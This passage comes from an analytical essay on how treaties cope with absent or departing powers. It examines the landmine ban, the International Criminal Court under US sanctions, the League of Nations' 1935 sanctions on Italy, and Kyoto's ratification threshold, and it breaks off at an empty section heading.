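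The remaining members responded mildly. At their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text did not reflect how serious the departures were. Nobody imposed a penalty, and the treaty provides for none. Five members left and Lebanon joined, so membership has fallen only slightly, from 166 to 162.

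Casualties have also been rising. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. This was 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and the highest total since 2020. About 84% of the victims were civilians.

All five withdrawing states were still members on 26 December 2025, so their departures can have had almost no effect on that year's total. Most of the increase came from Syria, where the count rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, although its figure fell slightly. Neither country has joined the treaty, and together they account for half of the world total. The total also includes victims of unexploded shells and of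 home-made mines laid by armed groups, so it is a better measure of the harm from past and present wars than of whether governments obey the ban.

### A non-party on the border

The five governments left because of Russia, a state that had never accepted the ban. They cited the worsening of their own security after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The dates do not quite support the common explanation that they wanted mines back because Russia was using them. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, yet all five neighbours stayed in the treaty for another eleven years. Mines can slow an invading army whether or not that army uses them, so Russia's neighbours would have had much the same reason to leave if it had invaded Ukraine without laying any.

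The countries that left did so because Russia had made membership a greater sacrifice for them. A country that joins the ban gains cleared land, foreign help and a good reputation, and gives up almost nothing unless it expects an invasion, in which case it gives up a weapon that the likely invader keeps. The departures were not leakage, since nothing suggests that Russia laid more mines because its neighbours had given theirs up.

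Russia is pivotal in effect for some of the treaty's purposes but not for others. Members can still destroy their stocks, clear their land and help the injured without Russia. But they cannot rid the world of landmines while Russia and several other governments go on making and using them, and they now seem unable to keep all of Russia's neighbours in the treaty. The drafters in 1997 could reasonably accept the great powers' absence because most of the treaty's benefits did not depend on them, though that absence mattered more to the few members that might one day have to fight a great power.

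Even those members did not all respond in the same way. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Lebanon joined although two of its neighbours, Israel and Syria, are outside the treaty and it had recently been at war with Israel. The states that left followed the treaty's procedure, giving notice and waiting the required six months, and the Baltic states and Poland promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Bower's theory would predict such a promise from governments that still feel the stigma. It will be tested if they begin to lay mines, especially if they do so before any attack.

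## The International Criminal Court: a working court that great powers can obstruct

The International Criminal Court claims authority over citizens of countries that reject it, but it depends on other states to enforce that authority. Its members have to arrest suspects for it, whereas members of the landmine ban only have to control their own armies.

### How the court claims authority over outsiders

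The court can try someone for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. A Russian officer who orders the killing of civilians in Ukraine can therefore face charges in The Hague, although Russia never joined. Some AI laws apply a similar principle to foreign companies that sell their products in the country that made the law. Aggression is an exception, because the court cannot try a non-member's nationals for it without a referral from the UN Security Council.

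The prosecutor can open an investigation when a member requests one, or without a request if the judges approve. The Security Council can also refer crimes committed anywhere in the world to the court. It did so for the Darfur region of Sudan in 2005 and for Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the court, but each can veto a referral and so block the court's usual route to crimes in countries that have not accepted its authority.

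According to the Hoover Institution, the US government supported a court in principle before the Rome conference, but objected to a prosecutor who could start cases independently. It wanted investigations to begin only at the request of the Security Council or the country where the crimes took place. The United States could then have vetoed any investigation of its own forces that that country had not requested.

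The US government also objects that it has not consented to the court's jurisdiction. Marc Weller, in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), traces this objection to an old principle that no international body may judge a state's conduct unless that state agrees. The US government extends that principle to its soldiers and officials. Defenders of the court reply that it tries individuals, and that countries have always prosecuted foreigners for crimes on their soil without asking the foreigners' governments. Weller adds that any state may already try the gravest international crimes wherever they took place, so states should be able to jointly give that power to a court.

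Some lawyers dispute this last step. A state's power to try a foreigner at home does not obviously include the power to transfer the case to an international body, especially when the case is really about another government's policy. The court's judges went further in a case about Myanmar, a non-party. They compared the court to the United Nations and held that its 120 founding states could create an institution whose legal standing does not depend on every state's consent. Weller supports the court but calls this argument "somewhat daring".

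### Who gets arrested

The court had 125 members when its president, Tomoko Akane, addressed the UN General Assembly in November 2026. In her speech, she welcomed Hungary's decision to cancel its withdrawal (Akane, 2026, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*). But six states had given notice of withdrawal during the court's reporting year, and a seventh had since taken steps to leave. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Niger, for example, will leave on 18 June 2027 (Nigeria Sun, *Niger hands in formal request to quit ICC*).

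Since 2002 the court's trial judges have convicted eleven people of war crimes or crimes against humanity. The latest was Mahamat Said Abdel Kani of the Central African Republic, in September 2026. Appeal judges later acquitted one of the eleven, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. This is a small output for a court that costs its members close to €200 million a year. At least two suspects were in custody awaiting trial in November 2026. At the end of the reporting year, 32 publicly known arrest warrants had not been carried out.

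| Suspect | Why the court has jurisdiction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rodrigo Duterte, former president of the Philippines | Killings in the Philippines while it was a member | Philippine police arrested him in 2025; his trial was due to open on 30 November 2026 |
| Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, Sudanese militia commander | Security Council referral | Surrendered in 2020; received a 20-year sentence in 2025 |
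| Khaled El Hishri, Libyan prison official | Security Council referral | Germany arrested him; his trial is due to open in May 2027 |
| Vladimir Putin, president of Russia | Alleged crimes in Ukraine | Still free; at least two members have let him visit |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli leader | Alleged crimes in Gaza; Palestine is a member | Still free; Hungary let him visit in 2025 |

The suspects in custody come from weaker countries, but arrests also depend on whoever has physical control of the suspect, because the court has no police of its own. Omar al-Bashir, president of Sudan until 2019, has been under a warrant since 2009 and has never reached The Hague. Duterte lost his protection when his family fell out with his successor, whose government arrested him. El Hishri was arrested after he travelled to Germany.

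A great power can protect its people more reliably, because other governments fear the consequences of arresting them. Akane reported that in March 2026 judges found that a member had failed to arrest Putin while he was on its territory. They had made the same finding against Mongolia in 2024. The judges can only refer such cases to the other members, who have no fixed penalty to impose. But the warrant still limits Putin's travel. In 2023 he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, which, as a member, would have had a legal duty to arrest him.

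Any trial of Putin therefore depends, in effect, on Russia's cooperation. Russia could not stop the trial of a militia commander from the Central African Republic, so the court can work quite well for some victims and hardly at all for others.

### Would members keep their promise?

The United States began testing members' commitment to the court in 2002. It asked governments, members or not, to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court. These agreements relied on the court's own statute, which bars it from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain other treaties. A US law passed the same year cut off military aid to members that refused to sign, except NATO countries and some other allies. More than 100 governments eventually signed.

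Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why*, examined why some governments signed and others refused. American power and the threat to military aid persuaded some to sign, but Kelley found that these explained only part of the pattern. Many governments that refused stressed the moral value of the court. Kelley also found that members with a strong rule of law at home tended to refuse because they thought a state should keep its commitments.

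This is better evidence of commitment than most treaty records provide. The selection objection to the landmine ban's record is weaker here, because a powerful outsider put pressure on members after they had joined and made the same request of non-members. Some members accepted a real loss rather than break their promise. They also outlasted the pressure, since Congress had repealed the aid cuts by 2008.

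But refusing to sign an agreement is much easier than arresting an American. No member has had to decide whether to make such an arrest, and Kelley's study cannot show what one would do. Many members also signed agreements, so the commitment was far from universal.

The United States now goes further and asks members to leave. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced this campaign in July. Chad's foreign minister said an American official had asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its withdrawal four days later.

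American pressure does not explain every departure. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave, accusing the court of neocolonial repression. All three have built ties with Russia. Rights groups accuse both armed forces and militants in the region of abuses, according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). Venezuela, the fifth country that Quell names, was under investigation by the court when it announced its exit. None of the five has a strong rule of law, which fits Kelley's finding. A harder test will come if the United States makes the same request of allies that depend on it for defence, as the State Department has said it will.

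### What the sanctions did

Since 2025 the United States has also attacked the court's daily operations through sanctions. An executive order of February 2025 lets the government sanction court officials. The order was a response to arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and to investigations that could involve American personnel in Afghanistan. It bars Americans from providing services to anyone sanctioned, and foreigners who do so can be sanctioned too. By August 2026 thirteen court officials were under sanctions, including Akane and eight of the court's other seventeen judges.

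The US sanctions affect court officials' private lives even in Europe. The Swedish report *Stängda konton* (Andersen, 2026) describes blocked credit cards, frozen bank accounts and cancelled digital services. In 2025 the chief prosecutor at the time lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Three judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

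On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court as an institution. Rubio said the campaign to dismantle it "piece by piece" would continue until it no longer threatened Americans, as AFP reported in *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The sanctions could affect almost all of the court's work. In the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton cites a court official's estimate that over 90% of that work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025.

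The US government has given companies six months to end their dealings with the court and has exempted some services. But European companies may stop working with the court before they have to. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* that ABN Amro, the Dutch bank that handles the court's finances, could face heavy American penalties if it keeps doing so after the sanctions take effect in April 2027. Losing access to the American financial system would cost a bank far more than the court's business is worth. On 2 December Amnesty International USA (2026) warned that the court might soon have no access to basic banking.

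The damage also extends to groups that help the court by gathering evidence and representing victims. Some now fear American retaliation if they continue, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). The court's member states moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and American visa restrictions. Akane had to address the UN General Assembly by recorded message.

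The European Union's Blocking Statute could forbid European companies to obey the American sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to use it before the exemptions expire. Sexton doubts that it would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, regards it as a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Among other urgent measures, Amnesty wants the EU to give the court access to public banking services, including the European Central Bank, which is probably harder to threaten than a commercial bank.

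The court has kept working. It convicted Said and confirmed the charges against Duterte while half its judges were under sanctions or about to be. It decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, and its deputy prosecutor says it has prepared for court-wide sanctions, as reported in The News International's *ICC 'buffered' itself against US sanctions, deputy prosecutor says* (2026). The most severe measures have not yet taken full effect, so the court's work up to December 2026 is weak evidence that it can withstand them.

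Russia has attacked the court too. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to prison terms of up to fifteen years. This restricts where they can travel, but the ICC does not use Russian banks or software. The United States can do more damage because American companies sell services that the ICC and its suppliers use every day. An international AI inspectorate that relied on American cloud computing would be vulnerable in the same way, whether or not the United States belonged to it.

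### Does the court defeat itself?

Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, anticipated much of this conflict in a 2003 article, *The Self-Defeating International Criminal Court*. He argued that the worst abusers usually stay at home, protected by their own forces, and that the court needs a powerful state's help to reach them. Often only the United States can provide that help. For example, Serbia surrendered its former president Slobodan Milošević to the UN tribunal for Yugoslavia in 2001 after the United States made aid depend on cooperation with the tribunal.

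Goldsmith argued that the court's claim of jurisdiction over the nationals of non-parties gave the United States a strong reason to oppose the court, so a rule meant to extend the court's reach would reduce it in practice. He also thought that fear of prosecution might sometimes discourage the United States from using force to stop atrocities.

Two of the court's convictions support his point about arrests. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013, and American forces in central Africa took custody of the Ugandan commander Dominic Ongwen in 2015. Although not a party to the court, the United States helped deliver both men to The Hague under a jurisdiction rule it rejects. The Biden administration later shared evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine, although Russia had not consented to the court's authority either. American help has depended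 on who the suspects were as well as on the rule.

Defenders also argue that arrests and convictions understate the court's influence. Bates (2025), in *Threats and Commitments*, studies how the court affects peace negotiations in civil wars. Its involvement pushes governments and rebels to include domestic trials in their peace agreements, as Saki explains in *Forcing War Criminals to Face Justice at Home*. The court can have this effect without holding any suspects. But the promised trials may never take place, and the pressure works only on people who think they might be sent to The Hague, which a great power's leaders have little reason to expect.

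Defenders also argue that Security Council control over the court's cases would have been unfair, because the five permanent members could have protected themselves and their allies indefinitely. Several African governments already accuse the court of selective justice, and that design would have made selectivity part of its law. Defenders add that a warrant nobody can execute today is still worth having, because governments change and suspects can lose their protectors, as Duterte did.

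The court's record of convictions seems to strengthen Goldsmith's argument. All eleven came from investigations that either the country concerned or the Security Council had requested, the two routes that the United States was willing to accept at Rome. The court's wider powers have lost it American support and have not yet produced a conviction. But it is far from certain that giving them up would have secured that support for long, since American policy towards the court has changed with almost every president. The case against Duterte began on the prosecutor's own initiative, and a guilty verdict would be the first to result from the power that the United States opposed.

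## The League of Nations: sanctions with a major supplier outside

Unlike the International Criminal Court, which needs its members to arrest people, the League of Nations needed its members to stop trading with a country that started a war. An outsider could undo these sanctions by continuing to trade with that country. The most detailed test began on 3 October 1935, when Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow League member.

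### The promise in Article 16

Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, a member that went to war in breach of its promises to settle disputes peacefully had committed "an act of war against all other Members of the League" (E-International Relations, *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security*). The other members promised to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The League's Council could recommend military action but not order it.

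The American refusal to join the League worried the members that would have to run a blockade, because the United States would probably claim a neutral's right to keep trading. In 1921 the League's Assembly adopted gentler guidelines for applying Article 16. The Swiss delegate, Giuseppe Motta, still defended them in 1935, arguing that the original text was "full, as it were, of explosive material". *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, includes the minutes of his remarks.

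Members could refuse to sell to the aggressor or refuse to buy from it, and an outsider weakens a ban on sales much more than a ban on purchases. A ban on sales fails if one outside country has enough of the goods to spare. Outsiders can replace the income lost through a ban on purchases only if they want the aggressor's products. In October 1935 the *Financial News* estimated that countries outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports, according to Papers Past's *Efficacy of Trade Ban*.

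### What members stopped selling to Italy

The Council found within four days that Italy had broken the Covenant, and in the Assembly only Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented. A committee of governments then drew up sanctions, most of which took effect on 18 November. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also stopped selling it transport animals, rubber, aluminium, tin, iron ore, scrap iron and several metals used to harden steel.

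The sanctions list did not include oil, coal, steel, pig iron, copper or cotton. It did include aluminium, which Winston Churchill later pointed out was almost the only metal that Italy produced in greater quantities than it needed (quoted in TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*). Spain's delegate complained at the time that Spanish mines had to stop selling iron ore to Italy, while any country could still sell it finished steel.

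France's delegate, Robert Coulondre, replied that League members did not control the world's supply of steel, oil or copper, so an embargo on those goods would not work. The ban on ore would at least make Italy buy steel abroad, which cost more than making it at home. The committee had therefore chosen goods that its members controlled, which left out some that Italy's army depended on heavily.

On 2 November Canada's delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel. The committee agreed in principle four days later, but the ban would start only when conditions would make it effective. Coulondre took this to mean that nothing would happen until the necessary outsiders cooperated. The Soviet and Romanian delegates, whose countries both exported oil, accepted his reading. Chile's delegate warned that if the ban started without that cooperation, non-members would collect a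 premium. Belgium's delegate noted that Italy could use the delay to build up stocks.

### American oil

Italy built up stocks, partly with American oil. The League's petroleum experts later put the US share of Italy's supplies at 6.6% for 1931 to 1934, although for lubricating oil it was nearly half. US oil shipments to Italy rose about sevenfold, from 348,091 barrels in August to December 1934 to 2,508,213 in the same months of 1935, according to *Italy and Abyssinia* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. At roughly seven barrels to the ton, the 1935 shipments equalled about a fifth of Italy's average purchases over five months that year. Their share of what Italy actually bought from August to December was probably a little lower, because Italy was buying faster than usual by then.

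League members had not restricted oil, so this increase was not quite leakage, but Italian buyers thought a restriction might come. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a working paper by the Oxford economic historian Ristuccia, reproduces an official index of Italian oil prices that rose by 41% between June and November 1935. Felice Guarneri, Italy's trade minister at the time, recalled that all the large oil companies in the country had promised to keep supplying it even under an embargo.

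The US government did not want this trade. President Franklin Roosevelt banned arms sales to both sides on 5 October, six days before the League's committee adopted its own arms embargo against Italy. But he had no legal power to stop oil exports, according to a State Department history reproduced in ibiblio's *Italian Conquest of Ethiopia*. On 15 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull publicly named oil, copper, trucks and scrap steel as war materials and said that increased sales to the belligerents went against US policy. A week later Italy's ambassador complained that such limits would be an "unfriendly act". In early 1936 Roosevelt again urged exporters to keep to "approximately the normal peacetime basis", in a statement reproduced by ibiblio.

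### What the petroleum experts concluded

The League asked experts from eleven governments whether an oil embargo would be effective, meaning only whether it could deprive Italy of most of the oil it needed. They reported on 12 February 1936. Italy had used about 3.5 million tons in 1935, and its stocks, including oil already at sea, would last three to three and a half months. They concluded that an embargo applied by every country would be fully effective once that oil ran out.

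The experts expected that an embargo by the sanctioning states alone would make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to get, but would not cut off its supply. They expected the embargo to be effective if the United States also held its oil exports to Italy to their level before 1935, which it could do without joining the League or ending those sales altogether.

The United States normally supplied only 6.6% of Italy's oil, but it could decide whether an oil embargo worked. It produced about two-thirds of the world's oil and had far more available for export than Italy could use. An embargo's success depended on how much an outsider could add if the other suppliers stopped selling, and the outsider's usual market share was a poor guide to that.

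Tankers presented the same difficulty, because Italy's own fleet could carry about half of its oil from the Gulf of Mexico and American and German ships could carry the rest. There was also a possible gap inside the League. Venezuela, a member and large oil exporter, had not stopped buying Italian goods or selling Italy the listed materials. The experts' draft mentioned this until Venezuela's representative objected, as the American consul reported in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*.

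The experts' figures also suggest that they reported too late. If an embargo had begun with the other sanctions in November, it would have become fully effective around the beginning of March. Starting it on the day of their report would have delayed that until late May, after Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, on 5 May.

### Would coal and oil have made a difference?

Ristuccia's working paper estimates what would have happened if members had stopped selling coal and crude oil to Italy in November 1935. Italy needed about 11 million tons of coal over the eight months of sanctions. It had 2.9 million in railway stocks, could mine about 1 million, and in fact imported 4.7 million from Germany, which had left the League. That would have left Italy 2.4 million tons short, or 22% of what it needed.

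A coal shortage of that size, spread evenly across all users, would have cut industrial output by 22%. But the 8.6 million tons available were more than the 6.4 million that industry and transport needed, so the government could have made households and other users bear most of the shortage. Mussolini had already stopped new building to save materials. Ristuccia concludes that Italy would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying it.

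The working paper estimates Italy's monthly demand for crude oil from production, prices and wages, then limits American exports to a "peacetime" level. The result depends heavily on what counts as peacetime, as the table shows.

| Study | Goods that League members stop selling | US exports to Italy | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| League experts, 1936 | All oil products | No limit | Oil harder to get and more expensive |
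| League experts, 1936 | All oil products | Level before 1935 | Effective |
| Ristuccia, working paper | Crude oil | Highest peacetime month, about 11,400 tons | Industrial output falls 28%, or hardly at all if Italy raises oil prices relative to wages |
| Ristuccia, working paper | Crude oil | Average peacetime month, about 2,000 tons | Industrial output falls about 80% |
| *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* | Crude, fuel oil and oil residues | Peacetime level for each product | Embargo could have succeeded |

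The estimates for crude oil deserve some suspicion. Italian trade statistics recorded only about 220,000 tons of crude imports in 1935, when the country bought about 3.8 million tons of oil in total, and most of the rest was fuel oil. It is hard to believe that losing some of the crude would have reduced industrial output by the same proportion. The model also predicts that Italian demand for crude would have been zero in June 1936.

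The published version of the study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), includes fuel oil and oil residues. Unlike the working paper, it concludes that an embargo by League members could have worked if the United States had simply kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. This is close to what the experts told the League in 1936. The published version is better evidence than the working paper because it covers most of the oil that Italy used.

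None of these studies shows that an embargo would have stopped the Italian army. The campaign in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tons of oil a month, and Italy had at least 700,000 tons in stock at the end of 1935. If the army had been supplied first, that stock would have lasted nearly two years even at the higher rate. Mussolini's reported remark to Hitler in 1938, that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, therefore cannot be literally true. An embargo would have worked, if at all, by damaging Italy's economy until the government gave up the war.

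### Was the American absence decisive?

The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* repeats the familiar account that the most effective sanction, an oil embargo, was beyond the League's reach because the United States, the largest oil producer, had never joined. In this account, Ethiopia's fate was clear once the Senate refused Roosevelt the power to stop oil exports. The experts' report supports the first point because it found that the effectiveness of an oil embargo depended heavily on the United States.

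But members had other ways to stop the invasion. Italy sent most of its troops and supplies to East Africa through the Suez Canal, where Britain had forces. The British Admiralty thought that closing the canal to Italian ships would be enough to defeat Italy, according to a history that Ristuccia quotes. TWL Ethiopia reports that Roosevelt later said the same. If they were right, the League could have stopped the war without the United States.

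An 1888 treaty promised to keep the canal open to all ships, even in wartime, and Italy might have responded to a closure by attacking British forces. According to *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024), a historian's summary of research in Italian, British, American and League archives, British leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy. Whether the United States was pivotal therefore depends on whether Britain could reasonably have accepted a risk of war. Article 16 suggests that it could, since members had promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

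The same fear limited what Britain and France would do about oil. According to Strang, there was no oil embargo because it might have provoked an attack, France wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy, and American companies were increasing their sales. Both governments hoped that Italy would help them contain Nazi Germany. In December 1935 their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia, but dropped it after a public outcry. The American representative in Geneva recalled hearing repeatedly that sanctions must not drive Italy to desperation.

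Events in March 1936 suggest that American oil was not the only obstacle to an embargo. On 2 March the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. That month the United States shipped only 170,655 barrels to Italy, about a sixth of the December figure (Hansard, 1936). This was still more than twice the monthly average for late 1934, but only about 8% of what Italy used in a month. American exports were therefore close to the level at which the experts thought an embargo would work, yet the members still did not impose one. They had some reason to doubt that exports would stay that low, because an embargo would have raised prices and tempted American companies back.

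Some people thought the League should have acted first. *American Oil for Italy*, on Papers Past, reports that Sir Archibald Sinclair, who led Britain's Liberals in the House of Commons, argued that asking for American help in advance was useless. He believed Americans would not tolerate large oil sales to Italy once those sales were clearly cancelling out other countries' sacrifices. Ristuccia also thinks Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to cooperate, but calls this a personal opinion. Nobody tested this idea, because the committee chose only to inform non-members of its decisions and left any approach to individual governments.

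A better argument for blaming the American absence is that Britain and France might have been bolder if they had expected American support in a wider war. But membership would not have guaranteed that support, since Congress was determined to stay out of foreign wars in 1935, and Britain and France held back even though they were members. Smith writes in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, a dissertation based on cabinet papers, that Britain reluctantly led the League into sanctions and that there would probably have been none without Britain. Strang attributes Britain's leadership partly to its voters, who strongly supported the League and were about to elect a new parliament.

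The war's length also mattered. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency and force it to abandon the campaign. Governments chose gradual pressure partly because they expected a long war, but Ethiopia's main armies collapsed within six months. If Ethiopia had held out until the end of 1936, the boycott might have worked with little American help.

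### Members that left

Japan and Germany had already given notice of withdrawal from the League when Italy invaded Ethiopia. Japan did so after the Assembly refused to recognise its conquest of Manchuria. Withdrawal took effect two years after notice, so Germany's membership ended the month Italy invaded. Germany supplied over 40% of the coal Italy needed during the sanctions, which made it as important to a coal embargo as the United States was to an oil embargo.

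These departures show that the League was already in trouble, and the American absence only partly explains them. Japan and Germany left because they wanted to expand and the League's rules stood in their way. Italy's departure in December 1937 was more a result of the League's failure than a cause of it. Mussolini announced that Italy would never forget the attempt at "economic strangulation", according to a document held by the University of Virginia Law Library.

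In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of sanctions pushed Italy, Germany and Japan to seek self-sufficiency and territory, so even a stronger League might have made them more dangerous. But Ristuccia notes that Italy's coal and oil imports rose in the years after the sanctions, despite a determined effort to do without imported fuel. A fuel embargo would still have seriously threatened Italy if the main suppliers had agreed to it.

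### What needed the United States and what did not

The League's health and economic work went better. In September 1935 Canada's delegate, Howard Ferguson, complained to the Assembly that the League's political failures got too much attention and this other work too little. The United States was partly involved in this work. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid for much of the League's health programme, and American officials and economists served on League committees. Some of the League's economic staff moved to Princeton, New Jersey, in 1940. The United Nations and its World Health Organization later took over much of the work.

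Counts of disease outbreaks and trade statistics are useful even if a large country is missing from them, and Americans could contribute to them without the Senate's approval. The boycott of Italian goods could also do much of its damage without the United States, given more time. The oil embargo, however, needed American restraint, though not American membership, because one outside supplier could replace everything that members refused to sell. Britain could close the Suez Canal without either, if its government was willing to risk war.

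## Kyoto and Paris: climate targets that depend on a total

An oil embargo against Italy needed only the few countries that had oil to sell. A climate treaty needs wider participation, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. The result depends on the world's total emissions, including those of countries that never joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 had very different designs, and the American absence damaged each in a different way.

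### Who could block Kyoto

According to the United Nations treaty record, the Kyoto Protocol had to meet two conditions to enter into force. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, and the industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The shares below come from the official table that the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) compiled for applying the second condition.

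| Country | Share of the group's 1990 emissions | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | Signed in 1998, never ratified |
| Russia | 17.4% | November 2004 |
| Japan | 8.5% | June 2002 |
| Germany | 7.4% | May 2002 |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | May 2002 |
| Canada | 3.3% | December 2002, later withdrew |
| Australia | 2.1% | December 2007 |
| All others | 20.9% | Mostly 2001 to 2003 |

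Countries that together had more than 45% of the emissions could keep the treaty from taking effect. No single country had that much, so at first none had a legal veto. But in March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the treaty. The remaining countries had 63.9%, which was 8.9 points more than the treaty needed. Without Russia they would have had only 46.5%, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto.

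Japan narrowly missed having a veto too, because the other countries would have reached 55.3% without it. But Japan could have blocked the treaty with just one partner of modest size, such as Canada or Australia. Ukraine had no effect on the percentage because the table covers only the 34 countries that had reported their emissions by the end of the Kyoto conference, and Ukraine had not.

By the autumn of 2004, the industrialised countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol accounted for about 44% of all industrialised countries' emissions. Russia's ratification raised the share to about 62%, and the treaty took effect on 16 February 2005, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

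### What the others obtained

Before the American withdrawal, the European Union had opposed demands from several countries for unlimited trade in emission permits and generous credit for carbon sinks, the forests and farm soils that absorb carbon dioxide. It accepted both demands at meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001 because it could no longer do without those countries.

In *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, Böhringer and Vogt show how far the sink credits loosened the targets. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level but could now let them rise to 7.9% above it. Japan's required cut shrank from 6% to 0.8%. In *The evolution of a climate regime*, Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues (2002) count the American withdrawal among the main factors in the breakthrough at Bonn and Marrakesh. The withdrawal helped the remaining governments finish the treaty, but the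 treaty lost much of its content.

Russia had already obtained easy terms in the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997), which let Russia and Ukraine emit as much as they had in 1990, although the collapse of Soviet industry had since reduced their emissions sharply. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) cites an estimate that Russian emissions fell by 30% between 1990 and 2000. Russia could comply without doing anything and sell its unused permits, which critics called "hot air", to countries over their limits.

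The American withdrawal gave Russia leverage but removed the likely biggest buyer of its emission permits. In 2001, estimates of what Russia could earn from selling them ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. A 2004 estimate put the figure between $150 million and $2 billion. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that fast growth would soon push Russia over its emissions limit, though most economists disagreed. Russia announced in 2002 that it would ratify, but did not do so for two more years.

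By then Russia mostly wanted to join the World Trade Organization, and the EU had insisted that it first raise its domestic gas prices to world levels. An American environmental group acted as go-between and suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify the Kyoto Protocol if the EU dropped this demand. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russian membership. Putin denied making a formal bargain, but said that the EU's willingness to accommodate Russia would help and that preparations for ratification would speed up.

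Henry and Sundstrom, who interviewed officials and campaigners, conclude that trade and Russia's image abroad mattered more to Russia's decision to ratify than income from permits. The timing supports their conclusion, although neither side formally acknowledged a link between trade and ratification. Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force without requiring Russia to cut its emissions.

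### How much of the cut was left

The United States had also been due to make most of the cuts. Böhringer and Vogt compared each region's target with a forecast of what it would emit in 2010 without the treaty. The table totals their regional figures in millions of tonnes of carbon a year, and small differences are due to rounding.

| | Original targets | After sink credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed in western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 344 | 285 |
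| Cut needed in the United States | 556 | 505 |
| Surplus permits in the former Soviet Union and central and eastern Europe | 376 | 451 |
| Net result with the United States | Cut of 525 | Cut of 339 |
| Net result without the United States | Surplus of 32 | Surplus of 166 |

Under the original targets, the American cut was larger than the whole group's net reduction, because the eastern surplus offset the other countries' cuts. Without the United States, the remaining countries' limits added up to slightly more than they expected to emit anyway. The sink credits made that excess five times as large. Hagem and Holtsmark's *From small to insignificant* (2001) gives the same reason for expecting much smaller global reductions and much cheaper permits without the United States.

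Countries can still have a reason to cut emissions when there is a surplus of permits, if sellers limit the supply. If sellers compete, the price falls to zero and buyers have no reason to cut. But Russia and Ukraine held most of the surplus and could keep some of it back to raise the price. *Market Power in International Emission Trading* (Böhringer and Löschel, 2001) found that this market power prevented Kyoto from amounting to business as usual after the American withdrawal. If the United States had stayed in, the sellers' market power would have made no difference to the climate, because American demand would have used up the surplus anyway.

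The same two economists later looked for ways around the problem, including compensating the sellers, in *Market Power and Hot Air in International Emissions Trading* (2003). Governments did not behave quite as the models assumed. The EU did not let companies use surplus Kyoto permits in its own carbon market, and much of the surplus went unsold, so the treaty could reduce emissions by more than the sum of its targets implied.

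### What researchers measured afterwards

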